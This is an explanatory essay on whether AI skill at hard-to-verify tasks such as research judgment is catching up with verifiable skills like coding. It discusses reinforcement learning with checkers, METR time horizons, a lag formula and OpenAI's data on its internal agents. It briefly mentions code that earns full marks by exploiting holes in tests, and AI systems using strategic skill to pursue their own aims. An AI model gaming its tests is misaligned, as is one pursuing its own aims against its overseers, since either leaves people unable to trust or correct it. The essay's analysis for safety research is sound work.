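# Signs that AI progress on hard-to-verify skills is catching up with verifiable domains

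## Why AI learns checkable skills faster, and why the gap matters for safety

Large language models are programs that learn to write text by training on huge amounts of it. Since 2024, their developers have also trained them to work through problems, and the gains have been uneven. Programming, mathematics and computer security have changed fast. In autumn 2026, Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* observed that lawyers, architects and college professors use the same models, but their professions have seen no comparable change.

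The usual explanation for why AI learns checkable skills faster is that developers can train a model much more intensively on tasks that a program can grade. A verifiable task has a result that can be checked quickly, cheaply and reliably, usually with a program. A hard-to-verify task, such as deciding which research question deserves a year of work, has a result that is expensive, slow or contested to judge. Some people who study AI risk find this gap reassuring, because if the most dangerous capabilities depend on hard-to-verify skills, they should arrive late and leave more time for safety work. That reassurance is less justified if the gap is shrinking, and judging whether it is requires knowing what causes it.

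### How a model learns from an automatic check

A model first learns by imitation, predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in mostly human-written text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, which Helen Toner explains for non-specialists in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. The model tries to solve problems, and the outcome of each attempt changes it. When an automatic checker decides the outcome, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

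*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such training problems by machine, describes one round of training. The training program draws a question, and the model writes a group of candidate answers. A verifier, software attached to that question, gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make rewarded answers more likely and the rest less likely.

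Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed, so the average reward is 0.25. A common variant of the method compares each attempt with the group's average. Training then makes the two successes, which score 0.75 above the average, more likely, and the six failures, which score 0.25 below it, less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore treats the search for rare successes as the method's main difficulty.

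Mathematics and programming suit this loop because their checkers already exist. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists algebra software, proof checkers such as Lean, and unit tests, which are small programs that test whether a piece of code works as intended. Toner argues that if human experts have to mark every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay them to mark, and harder tasks need scarcer experts. When marking is automatic, computing power limits the number of attempts instead.

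Even in verifiable domains, the checks have faults. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this weakness but holds that a reward only has to be reliable enough that pursuing it improves the real task. Passing a wrong answer does more harm, as when code that doesn't work earns full marks by exploiting a hole in the tests.

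Checkability also helps after training. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in spring 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that write their own tests for a large software project and then revise the code until it passes. Bad decisions do little damage because the next test run exposes them. For software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, the post estimated a 50% time horizon (the task length, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which a model succeeds half the time) of between a month and several years. That was roughly 20 times the figure for the standard task suite of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

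The same post sorts tasks into those a model can check for itself, those only the developer can readily check during training, and those that are harder for anyone to check. Its author estimates that performance drops most between the first group and the second. If that is right, a good part of the visible gap comes from models checking their own work during a task, and the gap overstates the difference in underlying skill.

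### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the pattern into a rule: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It starts from the observation that solving and checking can take very different amounts of effort. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. With an essay it can be the other way round, since checking every factual statement may take longer than the writing did. Wei names five properties that make a task trainable:

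- Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The verdict of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions by quality as well as pass or fail them.

"Proportional" is imprecise, as nobody has a unit of verifiability. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, and that virtually all the popular ones of the past decade had the first four properties. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers picked those benchmarks for being markable, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. The mechanism is a better argument for the rule, because AI learns more when it makes more attempts and gets a clear signal after each one.

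How easy a task is to check can also change. Once somebody writes an answer key or a thorough set of tests, everyone can check the task more easily. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 essay, argues that a task can also look uncheckable merely because models are still bad at it. The essay tested 12 models, released over three years, on reproducing an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper, and marked their attempts against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to reproduce the full experiment, but models had met steadily more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far off that no check could have separated better from worse, which is the eight-failures problem again. However, the essay could list the 14 requirements because the experiment had already been published, and nobody can write such a list for an idea that nobody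 has had yet.

### Four ways of being hard to verify

"Hard to verify" covers difficulties that have little in common, and there is no reason to expect training to overcome them all at the same time.

Some results are expensive to check. Toner's example is whether a certain chemical reaction pathway yields a certain substance, which has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to learn it. AI should master tasks like this first among the hard-to-verify ones, because the feedback is accurate and the only obstacle is its cost. A developer can pay for more experiments or automate the laboratory. In AI research, the equivalent is an idea that only a large and costly training run can test.

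Other tasks take a long time to verify. In Wei's example, it takes a second to propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but years to find out whether the diet is good for them. AI will probably improve at these tasks next, because their outcomes eventually become known and past cases can already serve as training data. The Mint opinion piece *Shield yourself* places bank loans and medical treatments in this group and predicts that AI will learn from them. But outcomes accumulate slowly, and other factors affect them in the meantime. In mathematics, it can take a century to judge a new concept, a theme of *AI and the future of math*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson.

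A third difficulty is the lack of an agreed standard. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They then used the scores to pair better proposals with worse ones, keeping only judgments made with strong confidence. Even so, they estimate that a human researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding agreement with typical judges or with a written list of criteria. The model then learns to match the judges, which roughly limits it to their level.

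The hardest tasks are those that judges systematically get wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. A model trained on the approval of physicists in 1870 would have learned to defend the aether, and more training would have made it better at doing so. Such tasks should therefore be the last on which AI improves, because optimising for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Checking whether the judges agree would not reveal these errors, since the physicists agreed with one another.

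This ordering is a prediction based on how each difficulty affects the training signal, and real tasks mix the difficulties. For example, a choice of research direction can be expensive to test, slow to show results, and contested.

### Practice needs a world that resets

A cheap, fast and accurate check is not enough if the model cannot practise. In the June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calls the missing condition "grindability", meaning that a developer must be able to run many attempts in parallel, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time and can be reset on demand.

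Patel's example is computer use, meaning operating ordinary websites and applications for someone. Success is easy to check, since an item, for example, was either ordered or not, but progress has been much slower than in coding. For a coding task, a developer can make a thousand copies of a software project and set an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) to work on each. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Developers can build replicas of popular sites instead, though this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects fast progress once models can write faithful replicas themselves. He also acknowledges other causes of the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual training data, so computer use illustrates the condition but does not prove it.

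Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*. He calls for an environment that a developer can reset, that allows many attempts efficiently, and that rewards each attempt automatically. Only the last of these concerns checking. Understanding AI draws a parallel with robotics, where a simulated robot can learn to walk because the floor does not react to it, but struggles to learn hammering because small errors in the simulated forces make the skill fail in the real world. People react far more than a hammer does, and a lawsuit, an election campaign or a new business depends on their reactions throughout. No one can rerun any of these a thousand times to find out which decisions led to success.

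That leaves two ways AI could catch up on hard-to-verify skills, which correspond to Toner's two questions. Developers may find ways to grade many more kinds of work automatically, or training on mathematics and code may improve judgment in other areas, an effect called transfer. Toner saw some evidence of both in 2025. A year later, Patel still called how far transfer extends an open empirical question.

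### The buffer argument

The hope that the gap buys time for safety work rests on two premises and a conclusion.

1. Some dangerous capabilities need good judgment on hard-to-verify tasks.
2. AI improves at such judgment more slowly than at verifiable tasks.
3. So those capabilities arrive later than progress in mathematics and code would suggest.

The extra delay is the buffer time. The capability people most often have in mind is automating AI research, since systems that could build their own successors might advance faster than anyone could test them. Automating research without human guidance would take skill at choosing research directions, designing experiments and planning under uncertainty. Planning under uncertainty also matters outside research, as does strategic advice, which could help a government or company outmanoeuvre its rivals, or help an AI system pursue its own aims.

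Redwood Research's post supports both premises. It argues that most research at AI companies needs either expensive checks or a lot of taste, though fast engineers with mediocre taste might still speed it up considerably. On the second premise, its author thought that taste and judgment were improving "substantially slower" than general skill at acting autonomously. When he tried to automate safety research with the models of early 2026, poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. This is one practitioner's experience, and newer models have since replaced the ones he used.

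An October 2026 measurement, however, suggests that models' research judgment is improving quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research problems. One separate coding agent did all the programming so that coding skill would not distort the comparison. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing power for experiments counts as having twice the expert's taste. By this measure, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But Sherburn found no such acceleration in final scores. The problems were also supplied in advance, each with a target score, so TasteVal tests judgment about experiments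 that take a lot of computing power to check, but not the choice of which problem to study.

Most of the other evidence also bears on the second premise. Agents' results on messy tasks, meaning real work with unclear goals or no clean test of success, test the premise for planning under uncertainty. Expert ratings of AI-produced research test it for choosing research directions and designing experiments, and forecasting records test it for strategic advice. Studies of transfer, and of training on open-ended tasks, test the reason behind the premise, because success at either would let judgment improve without a conventional checker. The first premise needs different evidence, about how far AI research can get with fast engineering and little judgment.

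A buffer may not do much good, because safety research also depends on judgment, perhaps more heavily than capabilities research does. Benchmark scores eventually show whether an idea makes AI more capable, but the most direct test of whether a superhuman system is safe would be to release it and watch, which nobody can responsibly do. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify", and Bowkis and colleagues argue similarly. However, *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that much safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that AI help with this part could assist with the rest. If the pessimists are right, the lag limits AI's help with safety more than its help with capabilities, and any buffer mainly gives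 human researchers more time to work.

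## How to measure whether the gap is closing

The second premise of the buffer argument compares two speeds, but much of the evidence people cite for or against it concerns only one of them. Someone who says that AI's judgment is "catching up" could mean any of these claims:

1. AI is getting better at hard-to-verify tasks.
2. AI is getting better at hard-to-verify tasks as fast as it is at verifiable ones.
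3. The lag is shrinking, where the lag is how long ago verifiable skills stood at the level where hard-to-verify skills stand now.

Only the third claim describes catching up. The first can be true even while judgment falls further behind. If the two speeds are equal, judgment stays the same number of months behind, and any buffer the lag provides remains.

### Calculating the lag

The calculation is short if both kinds of skill have a time horizon. Let Hv be today's horizon on verifiable tasks, Dv the number of months it takes to double, and Hf the horizon on tasks that need judgment. The base-2 logarithm of Hv/Hf is the number of doublings between them. Each of those doublings took the verifiable horizon Dv months, so:

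Lag = Dv × log2(Hv / Hf)

Suppose models can do verifiable tasks that take 40 hours, this horizon doubles every 4 months, and their judgment horizon is 1.25 hours. The verifiable horizon is 32 times as long, which is five doublings, so judgment lags by 20 months.

After a year, the verifiable horizon has doubled three times, to 320 hours. If the judgment horizon doubles every 6 months, it reaches 5 hours, a fourfold improvement that anyone using the models would notice. But the ratio between the two horizons is now 64, or six doublings, and the lag has grown to 24 months. The table shows the results after a year for other doubling times.

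| Judgment horizon doubles every | Judgment horizon after a year | Doublings behind | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 hours | 6 | 24 months |
| 4 months | 10 hours | 5 | 20 months |
| 3 months | 20 hours | 4 | 16 months |

The judgment horizon grows at least fourfold in every row, but the lag shrinks only when that horizon doubles every 3 months. The difference between the two horizons in hours would not show the lag shrinking, because it grows from about 39 to at least 300 in all three cases.

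If the judgment horizon doubles every Df months, the lag changes by 1 − Dv/Df months each month. It shrinks only if Df is smaller than Dv, and even then it may shrink slowly. If judgment doubled every 3 months, the lag in the invented example would fall by four months a year and take five years to disappear.

Judgment can also fall behind without slowing down. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If the doubling time for verifiable skills drops from 6 months to 4 while the doubling time for judgment stays at 6, a steady lag will start to grow.

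The lag is measured from past progress, so it can differ from the buffer time, which depends on future progress. Suppose a dangerous capability needs a judgment horizon of 160 hours. In the invented example, the verifiable horizon reaches 160 hours in 8 months. The judgment horizon needs seven more doublings. At 6 months per doubling, that takes 42 months, so the delay is 34 months, although today's lag is only 20. At 3 months per doubling, it takes 21 months and the delay is 13.

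METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. At a doubling time of four months, roughly what METR had measured for software, this is a steady lag of 21 to 27 months. The paper also found that the horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. It kept improving while its lag behind software tasks grew by almost ten months a year. Neither skill is mainly a matter of contested judgment, but they show that in practice some of the three claims can be true while others are false.

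### The verifiable side: METR's time horizons

METR's figures are the best-known source for Hv and Dv. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), covered 12 models and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

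The method needs tasks that the best models fail, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. Its *February 2026 progress report* described its expanded task suite as nearly saturated. With so few hard tasks left, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

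An interval that wide makes the lag very uncertain. From 5 to 66 hours is 3.7 doublings, or 15 months at four months per doubling. Even someone who knew the judgment horizon exactly could not have said whether the lag behind Opus 4.6 was, for example, 10 months or 25.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about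 a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These second-hand figures have no error ranges, so they are best treated as approximate. They give an Hv of about 40 hours and a Dv of a little under 4 months, close to the values in the invented example.

The 3.6 months does not establish a speed-up from the four months on METR's earlier chart, because changing the tasks can shift the result by that much. When METR moved to its previous suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's shorter account of the original study, reports that the same method gave a doubling time of under three months in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems for which people outside METR had estimated the human times. So whether a judgment horizon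 that doubled every three months was catching up would depend on which verifiable tasks it was compared with.

### How far to trust the horizons

Nathan Witkin makes the most thorough case against the measure in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He objects to the original tasks and to the people METR timed on them. A program scored every task, so none could depend much on judging what was worth doing. Models did not have to deal with other people or agents, and a single mistake rarely ruined an attempt. METR had rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and no model it tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

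Witkin also points out that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied most of the suite's tasks, had public solutions that models could have memorised. METR based the human times for the HCAST tasks it used on 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It recruited the participants mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewarded working slowly, although it also paid bonuses for speed.

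The complaint about realism matters least for measuring the lag, because the verifiable side of the comparison should contain clean, automatically scored tasks. It would be a mistake, though, to read the result as a measure of AI's general ability. The 30% figure also describes only the level of performance, while the lag depends on growth too. METR reported in 2025 that its exponential trend held among subsets of tasks sorted by messiness. This is mild evidence for the second claim, equal speed, but only for tasks that a program could still score.

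Memorised solutions are more of a problem, because they would raise the verifiable horizon and make the lag look longer than it is. If newer models had memorised more solutions, progress would also look faster than it is.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every task really took people half as long as METR thought, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable:

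- Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of lag. It would cancel out if the judgment horizon had the same error, which is a good reason to take both horizons from the same study. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR tended to give its harder tasks to its stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

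*How to game the METR plot* raises a different doubt. Because METR assumes that success falls with task length along a logistic (S-shaped) curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost automatically extend the straight line on the chart. This assumption may well make progress look smoother than it was. But it doesn't give a longer time horizon to a model that solves nothing new, so it casts more doubt on the trend's regularity than on its direction.

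METR's new suite addresses some of these criticisms by adding longer tasks, some of which the best models again fail, and open-ended tasks, which are somewhat more realistic. However, the human times are better supported in the old suite than in the new one, where Faisal reports that most are estimates. Cost is one likely reason. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. For the longest tasks, the horizon now depends partly on someone's opinion of how long the work would take.

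### Why the judgment horizon is harder to find

Measuring the gap requires tracking progress on both verifiable and hard-to-verify tasks. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that hard-to-verify tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

One obstacle is that the two kinds of skill usually have no common unit. TasteVal measures research taste by computing power saved, while METR uses hours of human work. Nobody knows how many doublings of one correspond to a doubling of the other, so Sherburn's 3-month doubling time for research taste doesn't show that judgment is catching up, even though it is shorter than METR's 3.6 months.

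*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the difficulty is general, because no scale of AI capability has steps of equal size. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If this is right, claims about the relative speed of progress depend on the choice of scale, and even hours of human work are only a convenient choice.

Equal proportional increases in a time horizon can reflect different gains in skill. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If judgment tasks behave the same way, their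 horizon would appear to catch up quickly in that range with little real gain in skill, and would then slow down.

For many judgment tasks, nobody knows how long a human takes. A researcher may think of a good question in a minute, after ten years of reading, and either figure could go into the calculation. The result also depends on who is timed. METR's testers knew the field but were new to the project, and someone who does that kind of work every day might finish up to ten times faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) mentions this, and finds that horizons derived from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's internal work. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so timing insiders on one kind of task and newcomers on the other could by itself create about a year of apparent lag.

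The formula also becomes unreliable when scores on a test level off. MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, and Lee notes that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024. A weaker skill, measured on a test where scores could still rise, would have narrowed the gap in percentage points however slowly it improved. Models now score near the maximum on many mathematics and programming tests, so a shrinking gap in scores is poor evidence that hard-to-verify skills are catching up.

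The formula assumes that the verifiable horizon has always grown at today's rate. Where there is a historical record, it is safer to look up when verifiable skills passed the level in question. According to the figures Lee lists, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, so a judgment horizon of 40 minutes in November 2026 would be 23 months behind. The formula, with Hv at 40 hours and Dv at 3.6 months, gives 21 months. GPT-4 reached a horizon of 4 minutes on METR's tasks in March 2023, so a judgment horizon of 4 minutes in November 2026 would be 44 months behind. The formula gives only 33 months, because progress was slower before 2024.

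Dates also help where there are no horizons. If models first matched a typical expert at competition mathematics in one year and at refereeing papers in another, the interval is a rough measure of lag. Measuring the same interval for the best experts would show whether the lag was shrinking. The "typical expert" standard may not be equally demanding in the two fields, which weakens the comparison.

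### Why pass/fail grading hides progress

The way researchers grade hard-to-verify work can also create or hide a trend. Suppose a research task has 14 parts, all of which must be right, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 80%, the model completes the whole task 4% of the time. At 90% it completes the task 23% of the time, and at 95%, 49%. Someone who recorded only complete successes would see almost no progress for a long time, then a sudden jump.

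Time horizons are built from such pass/fail results, so a judgment horizon could stay flat for several generations of models and then rise sharply, even if the underlying skill improved steadily throughout. The formula would show a growing lag during the flat period, and the sharp rise would then look like rapid catching up.

The reproduction test in *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* shows a pattern like this. The original experiment comes from *AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei that proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. In the version to be reproduced, the judge is a small image classifier that has to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Each picks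 its moves with a tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of the game. A correct program has to train the judge and run the debate.

Each of the 12 models made three attempts to meet the 14 requirements. GPT-3 lost track of the task soon after starting the classifier. GPT-3.5 defined the classifier correctly but made conceptual mistakes in the rest, and GPT-4 Turbo left empty placeholders for the hardest parts. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a real tree search and debate, in one of its attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close, but some of their programs lacked a minus sign on the liar's turns, so the liar helped its opponent. From GPT-5 on, most attempts substantially reproduced the experiment, and by GPT-5.6 all three did.

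A pass/fail score would not have shown more than two years of this progress. People who ask each new model for a research idea and reject every answer are also scoring pass/fail, so they could easily miss similar improvement.

However, this is one task with 36 attempts, and it mostly involves programming, where models have clearly improved quickly. The debate paper has also been public since 2018, so later models may have seen more discussion of it during training. The experiment shows that models can fail at a task for years while steadily getting better at it. It gives little reason to think that models are getting better at choosing research questions, where they could fail for years because they aren't improving.

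Partial credit can also mislead in the other direction. A program that meets 13 of the 14 requirements but has the wrong sign in the debate scores 93%, even though its results are worthless. The two ways of grading can also diverge widely on METR's new judgment tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that the best models' designs had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

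The rise in METR's grades supports the first claim, that judgment is improving. To support the third claim, someone would have to grade verifiable work in the same way and find that it took longer to improve from one grade to the next.

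## Agents on messy real-world work

Paid work is messier than most benchmark tasks. The client may not know exactly what they want, and mistakes can go unnoticed for months. So one sign that AI is catching up on hard-to-verify skills would be that, on work taken from real jobs, it more often produces results that the person who needed them can use. This success rate would have to rise faster than benchmark performance for the gap to shrink.

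Only some parts of messy work are hard to verify. Anyone can see that a floor plan is missing a bathroom, but the appeal of its layout is a matter of opinion. So it matters who grades the work and how much of it a program could have checked.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, whose researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents. Its 18 November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often these agents finish a research task without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

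These four numbers are enough to estimate a 50% time horizon. Like METR's method, the calculation assumes that the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures) fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. The midpoints of the shorter and longer bands on a logarithmic scale are 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

The agents' time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, grew 2.6-fold in seven months, from roughly 0.85 hours in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every 5 months. In March, the log-odds of success were −1.21 in the shorter band of task lengths and −1.90 in the longer one, so doubling a task's length lowered them by 0.69. Log-odds are zero at 50% success, so reaching that level from the shorter band takes about 1.75 halvings of task length (1.21/0.69), which gives the March horizon. The same calculation with October's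 log-odds, −0.16 and −0.62, gives the October horizon.

METR's latest benchmark horizon is about 40 hours, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. With these figures, the lag formula puts agents' work inside OpenAI about 15 months behind the benchmark, and the lag grows by about three months a year. Taken at face value, the growing lag is evidence against agents catching up on messy real-world work.

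However, the calculation is very crude. If the October rate for the shorter band were two percentage points higher or lower, the doubling time would be 4.4 or 6.3 months. Reading the same two straight lines at other success rates changes the doubling time even more.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 3 months |
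| 50% | 0.85 hours | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Depending on the row chosen, a reader could conclude that agents' performance on real work was catching up with their performance on the benchmark (first row) or that it had barely improved (last row). The rows differ because the agents' log-odds rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. If that pattern is real, agents' ability to occasionally finish long tasks is improving much faster than their reliability on short ones. But most of these horizons lie outside the range between the two midpoints, so the table is better evidence that the calculation is unstable than that the pattern is real.

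The tasks may also have changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the human times, updated its methodology for this comparison, and cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. Such a change could have a large effect on the overall success rate. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involve writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. If a quarter of all tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference code, agents would complete 39% of them. If researchers then learned what agents are good at and gave them equal amounts of each, the rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

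### Which research tasks agents finish

OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work covers 1 August to 18 October. Besides the two rates above, it gives a rate of 35% for launching training runs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists three broader categories from the same report, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds two tasks. Some categories may overlap.

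| Kind of work | Finished without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Checkability alone doesn't seem to explain this order. Inference code comes last, even though an engineer can run it, time it and compare its output with the old version's, while communication and analysis, which depend more on judgment, come near the top.

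One possible explanation is that monitoring a run or answering a question is a smaller job than rewriting part of a serving system. Another is that some failures are easier to notice. Bad serving code crashes or slows down, while a colleague may accept a decent-looking analysis without seeing what it missed. If the second explanation is right, the success rates are most inflated for the work that is hardest to verify, and the high figures for communication and analysis are weak evidence of good judgment.

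An agent can also finish a task without help and still not produce something useful. TechRadar notes that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. Some of OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it at scale, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

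The same researchers still value the agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, up from about $1,500 in September.

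These are the right people to ask because they need the work, but their answers cover everything the agents do. A researcher who gets code ten times faster would give up a lot to keep that speed, even if the agent had never produced a good idea.

These success rates barely measure agents' ability to choose what to research, which is the hardest part to verify. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI were doing more at every stage of research but still rarely did high-level planning. The researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pretraining (the first, imitative stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited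 it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore have happened with little change in agents' ability to choose research directions.

### Why real-work horizons look so short

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam draws a much stronger conclusion from company data: METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly mislead people about real work. He finds that agents can handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Google published its figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI number includes an upward adjustment, so its match with the rough 16 minutes in the table above is a coincidence.

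To compare these figures with benchmarks, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR has tested, five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model's index score roughly predicts its horizon. The predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours. At METR's latest doubling rate, a ratio of 33, or five doublings, is a lag of 18 months, and a ratio of 41 is a lag of about 19 months.

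Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks predicted. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The five-point rule implies that the 80% horizon should have doubled every 3.7 months. The two bands in OpenAI's data suggest a doubling time closer to 19 months, although that figure is a long extrapolation. Google published data for only one period, which isn't enough to show a trend.

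Part of the gap arises because METR timed newcomers, who may take up to ten times as long as insiders. If OpenAI and Google instead estimated how long their own staff would take, correcting for the difference could cut the ratios to between 3 and 4, and the lag from 18 months to six or seven. Naam accepts that the difference could be tenfold but correctly replies that the gaps are larger than that. The correction also doesn't explain the slow growth.

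Impossible requests might explain some of the slow growth. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or give the agent broken tools. If one request in ten is impossible for either reason, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If two in ten are impossible, it has to succeed at all the others, so its 80% horizon would stay close to zero however much it improved. To reach 50% overall, it would need to succeed at only 63% of the feasible requests. Naam adjusts for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and for tool errors, and finds that his conclusions barely change. Still, an 80% horizon from real work depends heavily on the size of that adjustment, so the 50% horizon is a safer basis for a trend.

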